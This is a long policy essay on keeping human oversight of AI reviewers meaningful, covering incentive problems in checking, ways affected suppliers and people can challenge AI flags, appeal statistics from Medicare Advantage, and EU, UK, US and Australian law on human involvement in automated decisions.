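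A more accurate AI reviewer would produce fewer false flags and need less human time, but it would also make the remaining human checks harder to sustain. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI is nearly always right, someone who approves everything unread will look almost as accurate as someone who checks carefully. An employer who rewards accuracy must therefore offer larger rewards as the AI improves to make checking worthwhile.

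Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the result in a simple model. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. A person who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final output is correct with probability

1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

Checking improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong, so its effect shrinks as the AI's error rate, *p*, falls. Suppose a proper check catches 80% of errors and takes effort that the official values at 10, while an official who doesn't check catches none. If the office pays a bonus *R* for every correct final decision, checking is worthwhile only when *R* × *p* × 0.8 is at least 10, so the bonus must be at least 12.5/*p*.

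| How often the reviewer is wrong | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|
| 68% (flagged contracts in the hypothetical office) | 18 |
| 5% | 250 |
| 0.6% (unflagged contracts in the hypothetical office) | 2,150 |

The office would pay the highest bonus on almost every contract, because nearly all the final decisions would be correct anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and payment for agreeing with colleagues also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, as long as pay depends only on accuracy.

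Officials don't usually earn a bonus for each flag, and many care about doing good work. The model also leaves out fines, so it doesn't cover an official who fears dismissal. But an official still gains little from checking something that is almost never wrong. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention. An organisation may then rationally delay adopting a more reliable AI, trust it completely and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

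The problem in the hypothetical office is with the 1,720 contracts that the reviewer passes. Only ten of them break a rule, so anyone asked to check them will soon stop expecting to find anything. The flags are not yet a problem, because officials who check them find an error about two times in three.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer secretly replace the AI's output with a wrong one in a small share of cases, and pay a bonus only when the person corrects it. If the office plants errors in 5% of cases, the bonus *b* in the example must satisfy 0.05 × 0.8 × *b* ≥ 10, so *b* is at least 250. The expected payout is then 10 per case, which just covers the effort, however good the AI reviewer becomes. Similarly, airports project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The EDPS recommends this method partly because screeners learn immediately whether they caught the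 threat.

A procurement office would have to adapt this. Yin and colleagues had data labelling in mind, where a wrong label on a test item harms nobody. A planted flag must not delay a real supplier, so the office should use closed or invented contracts. It also needs to plant correct flags and breaches that the reviewer appears to have missed, because officials rewarded only for catching false flags would learn to override everything. The test cases must look like ordinary ones, and past mistakes that officials have already corrected are a good source.

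The office can also make the reviewer's weaknesses predictable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises that an AI that is reliably strong on some tasks and reliably weak on others is easier to oversee than one with the same moderate error rate on every task. If the reviewer almost never misreads the register of barred suppliers but often picks bad price comparisons, officials can spend most of their 93 hours checking prices.

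Even willing officials may lose the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from dealing with the AI's failures and forget when they leave cases to it. To keep their skill constant, they must work at least this share of cases themselves:

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast skill fades. If learning and fading are equally fast, officials must handle 60% of cases themselves when the reviewer is wrong 68% of the time, but 95% of cases when it is wrong 5% of the time. These shares fall if officials also learn from checking correct outputs. If they learn half as much from those as from failures, the 95% drops to about 66%.

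These percentages come from a theoretical model with invented rates, and no procurement office would buy a reviewer and then do 95% of the work by hand. An office could instead pick the few skills it must keep, such as judging whether two laptops are comparable, and have officials practise them on a share of contracts without seeing the reviewer's verdict.

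## How people affected by a flag can challenge it

Officials with enough time and a clear file will still make mistakes. In the hypothetical procurement office, officials who override 60% of wrong flags and 20% of correct ones let 76 wrong flags stand each month, and a supplier can lose its contract over each one. They also approve 18 contracts despite a correct flag, which can harm rivals who followed the rule or members of the public who pay for the contracts or depend on them.

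In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller draw lessons from Australian administrative law, which gives people ways to dispute government decisions. Their list of its main features is informal, based on the lead author's legal training and government experience, and they did not test it on an algorithm. The list still gives a sensible order for a challenge procedure, starting with whether the person knows there is anything to challenge.

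### Telling people that a flag counted

Best practice in Australia is for an agency to warn people when a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond before it is final. The agency then tells them the decision and explains how to seek a review.

It makes more sense for the procurement office to write to a supplier when an official intends to accept a flag than to write about every flag. Officials override 132 of the 280 flags each month, and letters about those would worry many suppliers needlessly. The office would send 148 letters a month instead. The laptop supplier could then correct the comparison before the office turned to someone else.

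The usual failure is that nobody tells affected people that they can appeal or how automation was used. Many US patients don't know they can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the UK data protection regulator found many employers did not explain to job candidates how they used automation in recruitment.

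Telling people about a flag helps little if they aren't told how to challenge it. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal a platform's decision. Some of those 245 said they did not know how to appeal or expected no response. Some users who did appeal said the platform had told them they could, but not how.

The letter should also explain how much the flag affected the decision. If the official would have refused the contract anyway because an approval was missing, correcting the price comparison won't help the supplier.

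### Giving reasons that someone can answer

An Australian statement of reasons contains the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, also calls for an explanation of the particular outcome that does more than repeat the privacy notice. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

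For the laptops, the office could send the supplier the price limit and the list of past purchases used to set it. The supplier could then reply immediately that the earlier machines had half the memory. If the office says only that the bid was poor value, the supplier has to guess why.

Sometimes the organisation can't give reasons because its vendor won't release them. The Houston school district evaluated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical measure of academic growth, and in some cases used it to end their contracts. The company that designed EVAAS treated its source code and methodology as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this left them unable to challenge the terminations meaningfully, in breach of their right to due process. An office buying a reviewer should therefore secure the right to disclose whatever an affected person needs, which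 is often much less than the source code. For example, the laptop supplier needs only the list of purchases.

Where explaining every output is infeasible, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes, including published principles on what the system will and won't do, and short, plain-language letters giving reasons when the consequences are significant. The principles alone would not help the laptop supplier, whose complaint is that the reviewer didn't follow a principle such as "We compare similar items."

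### Submitting evidence

The ICO's draft guidance requires organisations to let people give their view of an automated decision, including information the organisation may have missed. In a tender, the office must also decide which evidence to accept. A supplier should be able to explain the bid it already made, for instance by sending the specification sheet, but not to cut its price or offer better laptops after reading the objection, because its rivals had no such chance.

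An organisation can also demand documents it doesn't need. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for those over 65. They often require prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that insurers refused some requests for lack of documentation even though the existing medical records were sufficient.

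A demanding procedure favours people who have help. The Los Angeles Times describes Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with bile duct cancer, whose insurer repeatedly refused to cover a liver transplant. The insurer eventually approved the operation after she used a company whose AI helps write appeal letters. A procurement office could make a flag easier to challenge by listing each fact behind it on the form, with space beside each fact for a correction and an attachment.

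### A second look by someone else

*Designing for Contestation* asks whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision. It may well, since Simpson and colleagues found that a model can repeat the same mistake on every rerun. Running the reviewer again on the same laptop file therefore does not count as reconsidering the flag.

A human reviewer can also repeat the original decision by reading the flag and the first official's reasons and agreeing with both. The ICO's draft guidance says the person reviewing an automated decision should have the authority to change it, suitable training and access to the original facts, and should consider any new evidence. Spot checks don't meet the requirement for a review, because the affected person must be able to start it. The procurement office should choose a reviewer who didn't make the first decision and doesn't report to the official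 who did. That person could read the contract and the supplier's evidence before opening the flag.

The office also has to decide what the second person may examine. In Australian law, merits review covers whether the decision was right on the facts, law and policy, while judicial review covers only whether the process was lawful. The laptop supplier needs merits review, because someone who checked only the procedure would see that the official had opened the flag, given a reason and met the deadline, and would let the decision stand.

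### Deadlines and remedies

Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation must act on a challenge to an automated decision within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests, provided it explains the delay within the first month. These deadlines are too long if the office plans to buy the laptops elsewhere next week. The office could wait five working days after its letter before signing with another supplier, and answer simple factual challenges in that time. If the order is too urgent to wait, the letter should say so.

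If the second official misses the deadline, the case should pass automatically to a named deputy, so that the appeal doesn't go unanswered. Some users in Myers West's survey never received a reply to their appeal, which for them had the same effect as a refusal.

Before the contract is signed, the office can withdraw the flag and put the supplier back in the competition. Afterwards, it may be able to offer only compensation, such as the cost of preparing the bid. In Australia, a merits review can replace the decision, while a court conducting judicial review can only order the original decision-maker to decide again. Sending the laptop case back would be pointless if the same official relied on the same five purchases again.

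Correcting one case can leave in place the fault that caused it. Abiri argues that remedies should fix both outcomes and rules, and the ICO warns that frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. When the laptop supplier wins its challenge, the office should look for other flags that relied on the same product code and reopen those decisions, even if the suppliers never complained.

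### Going to an outside body

People who lose an internal review often have to work out for themselves where to appeal next. But in Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

Automatic outside review may also make insurers more careful. The inspector general has suggested that it gives them a reason to look closely at the first appeal. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, analysed the largest insurers' figures for 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. However, the three markets cover different people, so the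 gap may have other causes.

Automatic referral would be excessive for a small laptop order but reasonable for a contract that a firm's survival depends on. For other cases, the letter can name an ombudsman or auditor. An ombudsman can also investigate faults that no single complainant could see, such as one misreading that affects a dozen hospitals.

### When an official overrides a correct flag

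A rival bidder has a harder time challenging an override, because it learns that it lost but gets no letter about a flag on the winner's contract. The office can't disclose only its mistaken overrides, because it believes all 132 of its overrides are right. To give bidders harmed by the 18 mistaken ones a chance to challenge them, it must disclose every override to the bidders in that tender.

Standing is the right to bring a challenge. In Australia, a person generally needs to have been affected by the decision, and the tribunal can hear only the types of case that legislation assigns to it. A supplier should clearly have standing when a flag stops its contract. If an official overrides a flag, every bidder in that tender should have standing, because they priced their bids assuming the rule applied. A firm that did not bid also has a fair complaint if it can show that it sells such laptops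 and that the limit kept it from bidding.

It is harder to decide how members of the public should be able to bring challenges. Someone who suffers a specific harm, such as a patient whose hospital bought unsafe equipment, should be able to bring a full challenge. A taxpayer who only objects to the price should be able to report it to an auditor, who decides whether to investigate.

Losing bidders have a reason to complain about everything, and some would use a challenge to delay a competitor. The office can require them to name the rule and the fact in dispute, but it must then give them enough information to do this. It can also limit suspension of the contract to cases where the alleged breach is serious. Rivals also need to be able to challenge the contract itself, since some breaches never raise a flag.

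### Disclosure and gaming

The main argument against disclosure is that people will learn to pass the check without following the rule. A supplier who knew the reviewer matches laptops by product code could list its machines under a code whose past purchases were more expensive. A buyer who knew it checks each order separately could split a large purchase into several small ones.

The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep some detection methods secret, but a poor reason to hide the rule or the facts of someone's own case. A supplier who knows the price limit can game it only by staying below it, which the rule requires anyway. Prices may rise towards the limit, but the office can deal with that by comparing bids.

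A supplier that receives several lists of comparison purchases will eventually work out how the reviewer chose them. The office should usually accept this risk, because the supplier can't answer the flag without the list. The office can also make the test harder to cheat, for instance by comparing memory as well as product codes, which would prevent some false flags too.

UK law offers a model for cases that do require secrecy. The *Data Protection Act 2018* lets a law-enforcement body withhold the usual safeguards for an automated decision where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation. The body must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A procurement office that suspected bid-rigging could likewise withhold the usual safeguards and have a second official review the flag without waiting for a challenge.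 That official would hear only one side, so the office should give the supplier the reasons once the investigation ends.

Disclosing the reasons for overrides makes it harder for an official to favour a supplier. But if outsiders can see only the overrides, officials will again find it safer to accept flags, so the office should disclose its reasons for accepting them too. It should also describe a flag as an unconfirmed query, because a false report of overcharging could damage an honest firm. The table sets out one workable arrangement.

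| Person | What they can challenge | What the office discloses | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier whose contract a flag would stop | The flag and the decision to accept it | The rule, facts, comparison purchases and official's reasons, before the decision is final | Withdraw the flag and reconsider the bid |
| Other bidders in the tender | An override, or an unflagged breach | The rule, the override reason and its evidence, without confidential prices | Reconsider the award before signature, or compensation afterwards |
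| Member of the public with a specific harm | The resulting decision | The same as for other bidders | Stop or correct the harm |
| Anyone else | Nothing individually, but they can report a breach | Regular totals of flags and overrides for each rule | An auditor or ombudsman may investigate |

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Few organisations publish the outcomes of challenges to their AI reviewers. Medicare Advantage data are a useful substitute because insurers in the programme check proposed treatment against coverage rules, sometimes with AI, and must report the results. The published figures don't separate automated refusals from human ones.

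According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all refusals were wrong, but people choose which refusals to appeal. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of those that the insurer reverses, and *u* the share of the remaining refusals that are wrong. If every appeal reaches the right result, the share of all refusals that are wrong is

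*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

For 2024, the first term is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9.3%. The value of *u* is unknown, so the appeal figures are compatible with any overall error rate from about 9.3%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

The inspector general's study narrows the range for 2019. Experts examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week in June, and estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, people appealed only 7.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or about 6% of all refusals. A reversal doesn't always mean the refusal was wrong, because the appeal may have supplied a missing document. On these figures, roughly 7% to 14% of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, depending on how many reversals corrected real errors.

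An error rate of 13% is far below 80%, but if it also held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests that year, more than the total number of appeals.

Reversal rates also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. For the same month, ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The inspector general was concerned by the 95% figure because of the refusals that nobody had appealed. This concern is reasonable, because a rate that high suggests a fault in the initial review that would probably also affect some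 patients who did not appeal.

A low reversal rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because it could mean that the first decisions were good or that the second person agrees with all of them. The newest figures are even harder to interpret because the federal rule requires insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

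The procurement office could misread its own figures in the same way. Its officials accept 148 flags a month, of which 76, or 51%, are wrong. If 20 suppliers challenge their flags and 16 win, the reversal rate is 80%, well above the true error rate. Yet 60 suppliers with wrong flags have received no remedy. The reversal rate also doesn't measure how many other contracts the office should have stopped.

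### Rights under EU and UK law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the version the UK inherited, which allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. Safeguards for the person affected include the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In an earlier post on the GDPR, the ICO warned that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures".

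The UK replaced this article with a more permissive one. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. *Article 22C Safeguards for automated decision-making* requires organisations to give people information about a decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

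These rights have a large gap for advisory flags. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated only if it involves no meaningful human involvement. If an official really considers the laptop flag and makes a mistake, Article 22C does not apply. The article also protects only individuals whose personal data an organisation uses, so a company bidding for a contract can't rely on it.

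Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with AI advice. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

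*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Act's article does not oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. It is also limited to most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Public procurement is not on the list. Since the right belongs to a person "subject to" the decision, a rival harmed by someone else's approval would probably struggle to use it.

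According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86. But they did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until then, a person asking for an explanation may find that no system legally counts as high-risk.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by digital rights groups, warns that this encourages companies to launch before the deadline. The critique gives a separate date of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A bank that installed a loan reviewer in November 2027 and never changed its design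 significantly might therefore never have to give its customers an explanation under Article 86.

Bidders may have a separate right under procurement law to protest, as TRAX did over the US Army contract, but they won't necessarily learn that an AI reviewer took part. The procurement office should therefore put its own challenge procedure in the tender documents, so that suppliers can read it before they bid and hold the office to it afterwards.

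## What the law requires of the human role

The EU and UK rights to contest an automated decision depend on whether a person or the system made it. Most of those rights don't apply if an official properly considered the flag, but they may apply in full if the official only clicked "accept". Courts and regulators therefore look at what the official did, and an organisation can't decide whether the rights apply by describing its AI reviewer as advisory.

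### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can argue that its decisions fall outside the article because staff make the final choice, and a company that only supplies a score can argue that it makes no decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took the latter position. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients made the actual decisions. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

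The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain the score, which it generally can't do because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The agency could explain the score but would have no duty to do so.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a ban in principle, which holds even if nobody complains. Supplying such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the required safeguards are in place.

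As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the result rests on the factual finding of the German court that referred the case that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If banks had often lent despite a poor score, the score might not have been a decision.

This makes the acceptance rate of an advisory flag legally relevant. In the hypothetical procurement office, officials accept 148 of 280 flags, or about 53%, which is well below "almost all". But an overall average can hide a single rule on which they accept 58 of 60 flags. A high rate is not conclusive either, since officials should accept nearly every flag from a test that is nearly always right. The judgment gives no percentage, and it concerned a score that one company sent to another, so it is less certain how far it applies to a reviewer that an office runs for its own staff.

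### Uber's reviewers

When the software and the staff belong to the same organisation, the dispute is usually about whether the staff contributed meaningfully to the decision. Uber drivers sued in the Netherlands after the company deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found the human review little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

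In a later case with no human review, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about its drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended accounts for suspected fraud, and it had also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

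The fine was almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, and the company has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber calls the amount disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had committed a separate breach by failing to tell drivers about the automated decisions.

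The fine is much larger, but the 2023 ruling is more useful to someone designing an advisory system, because that case did involve human reviewers. It suggests that an organisation relying on its reviewers must be able to prove they were competent to disagree with the software.

Buying the software from a vendor doesn't remove this duty, which Hennis argues falls on the organisation that decides about the person. A contract can make the vendor responsible for logs and accuracy tests, but it can't supply a competent official inside the procurement office. After the SCHUFA ruling, the vendor may also have duties of its own, because its output may itself count as the decision.

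### The UK test

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, regulate solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts these decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. Article 22D lets ministers specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

The statute gives little detail on what makes human involvement meaningful, but the regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 gives much more. Suppose a self-employed translator bids for a contract, and the procurement office's AI reviewer flags the bid because past performance reports seem to show late deliveries. The table applies the criteria in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) to that flag.

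| What the draft guidance expects | What it means for the translator's bid |
|---|---|
| A person reviews the decision while it can still change | The official looks at the flag before the office rejects the bid |
| The person has the discretion and authority to alter the outcome | The official can keep the bid in the competition |
| The person has suitable training in the system's logic, limitations and risks | The official knows that the reviewer can mistake an agreed extension for a late delivery |
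| The person takes account of the relevant data | The official reads the performance reports as well as the reviewer's summary |
| This happens for every decision | The official does the same for every flagged bidder, since spot checks leave some decisions unchecked |
| The organisation records the involvement | The file shows what the official read and decided |

One example in the guidance closely resembles an advisory flag. A clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, even though the software prompted the review. In another example, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer complains. That decision counts as automated because the person is involved only after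 it has been made.

Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement. However, the ICO also says that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has a machine reject the others.

This exception could matter a lot to governance reviewers, which exist to apply rules that people wrote. It gives some support to Meta's Rob Sherman, who argues that people make the decisions when they write the rules. But the exception is probably narrow. Looking up the translator in a register of barred suppliers resembles the payment-card example. Reading five performance reports and concluding that the translator is unreliable is an evaluation of a person, even if somebody wrote a rule against unreliable suppliers. Most of what a language-model reviewer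 does is closer to the second task.

The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions closed on 29 May, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*. On 13 November *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. A statutory code of practice will follow.

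An office should check its procedures before the final text is published. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment, says that its guidance already required active involvement under the old Article 22. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO's advertising report likewise says that a decision with some human involvement can still fall under the rules.

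### What the regulator found among recruiters

The recruitment report shows how easily an organisation can misjudge whether its decisions are solely automated. The ICO dealt with more than 30 employers, Mondaq reports. Most believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

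In one case study, the software rated each candidate red, amber or green and also gave the manager the candidate's answers. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. According to the ICO, the rejections of the red candidates were solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

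The test therefore applies to each decision separately. In a single hiring round, a human can choose the successful candidate while the software rejects another. The same could happen in a procurement office if officials carefully checked flags on large bids but accepted without checking those on small bids, which the self-employed translator is more likely to have made.

By the same reasoning, if staff approve every unflagged grant to an individual without reading the application, those approvals may also be solely automated. The applicants have little reason to complain, but the office should still know that it is approving grants this way.

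Surveys of organisations may overstate how common human checking is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment report would presumably also have said they checked outputs. The assessment also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", which may partly explain why only 1% of UK businesses handling digital data reported automated decision-making in 2024. By contrast, the recruitment report cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

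The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, including human review on request. The second option deserves more attention. If a check is simple and accurate, candidates may be better off with an openly automated decision that they can contest than with a tired manager's approval that removes their right to do so.

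### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The EU AI Act requires companies to make human oversight possible in advance, whereas the GDPR's test, applied afterwards, is whether a person made the decision. The Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, mostly those listed in Annex III.

Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that makes the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

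Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Effective human oversight needs both duties. A vendor that sells an employer a recruitment tool has done much of what Article 14 requires if the tool shows why each candidate got a low score and lets the recruiter reverse it. But if the employer tells recruiters never to reverse a score, the employer breaches Article 26, because the recruiters lack authority. Even well-trained recruiters will struggle to oversee a tool that shows them only the word "red".

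The reference to automation bias is a fairly weak protection. It requires the provider to help people stay aware of the bias, but someone can be aware of it and still follow the software. The manager in the ICO's case study had been trained to review every candidate but didn't.

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, delayed the Act's high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, so the two articles do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then get the more lenient treatment described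 earlier. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, so the delay doesn't allow an employer to rubber-stamp rejections.

Some governance reviewers will be exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2027, because Article 6(3) of the Act excludes certain Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions. One exemption covers a system that checks a person's completed assessment for departures from earlier decision-making patterns, provided that it doesn't replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. A bank's tool that audits completed personal loan decisions might qualify, but one that flags applications before the loan officer decides probably would not. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

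### Rules in the United States and Australia

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some rules cover particular sectors or government agencies. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgement before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, including software.

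The Arizona rule requires a doctor for every such refusal, so there is no need to argue about whether a machine decided. It applies only to refusals, so insurers can still automate approvals, which makes sense where a wrong refusal does the most harm. The rule's weak point is the word "solely", since a doctor who spends a few seconds on a file could claim to have considered it. An insurer would need records of what the doctor read to show that the review was real.

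Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to have safeguards such as impact assessments, training and a chance to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. An AI system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety.

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that this wording has created a loophole. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) declared several tools not high-impact because its staff did not fully rely on their output. One is a network of surveillance towers that alert border agents when they detect a person. DHS says the towers merely give alerts. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves,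 so the alerts determine where they go.

Froude is right about the towers, and the same point applies to governance reviewers. In the procurement office, the reviewer determines which 280 of 2,000 contracts get careful review, whatever officials then decide about them. Froude also argues more broadly that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. That is probably true, but the degree of influence varies. The call workers in Allegheny County used the risk score and still drew on other information when the score was wrong. A test that treated any influence as decisive would classify every advisory flag as an automated decision.

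Australia's disclosure rule covers advisory tools. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in a computer program to make or inform a decision that significantly affects someone. According to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), the regulator's guidance includes programs that are a key factor in a human decision. An organisation therefore can't avoid disclosure just by having a person approve the result. But it only has to disclose the practice in general, so the translator won't learn from the privacy policy that they lost a contract because of a flag.

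### How the tests apply to the procurement office

Most of these rules protect individuals, but many governance flags concern organisations. The table shows how the European rules would treat four flags in the hypothetical office. "Possibly" means the rule would apply if the official rubber-stamped the flag and the effect on the person was significant.

| Flag | GDPR Article 22 or UK Articles 22A–22D | AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 |
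|---|---|---|
| A company's laptops seem overpriced | No, because the decision is about a company | No, because Annex III doesn't list public procurement |
| A self-employed translator seems unreliable | Possibly | No, for the same reason |
| A job applicant doesn't seem to meet the office's hiring rules | Possibly | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| A buyer seems to split purchases to avoid a limit, and the flags count in the buyer's appraisal | Possibly | Probably, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers' behaviour |

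An office might not expect the last row to apply to it. It may buy a reviewer to check contracts, which is outside Annex III, and later use the flags to assess its purchasing staff. Managers might also let software rank officials by how often they override flags. Either use would change the system's purpose and could change its legal status.

None of these rules help the laptop supplier. They also wouldn't help a museum that lost its grant, or most of the contractors that the Veterans Affairs tool flagged, even if they were in Europe. They would all have to rely on procurement law, ordinary rules about fair administration, or the office's own procedure. Annex III covers the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. Erste Bank's prototype checks loans to companies, but a very similar tool for personal loans could be high-risk.

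An office could run separate procedures for people and companies, but it would have to sort every flag correctly. The ICO advises organisations that can't reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly to apply the safeguards to everyone. The procurement office would likewise find it simpler to use the draft guidance's criteria for every flag that could lead to someone losing a contract. The law doesn't require this for the laptops, but the official needs the same authority, training and access to the file to get that decision right.

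### Green's objection

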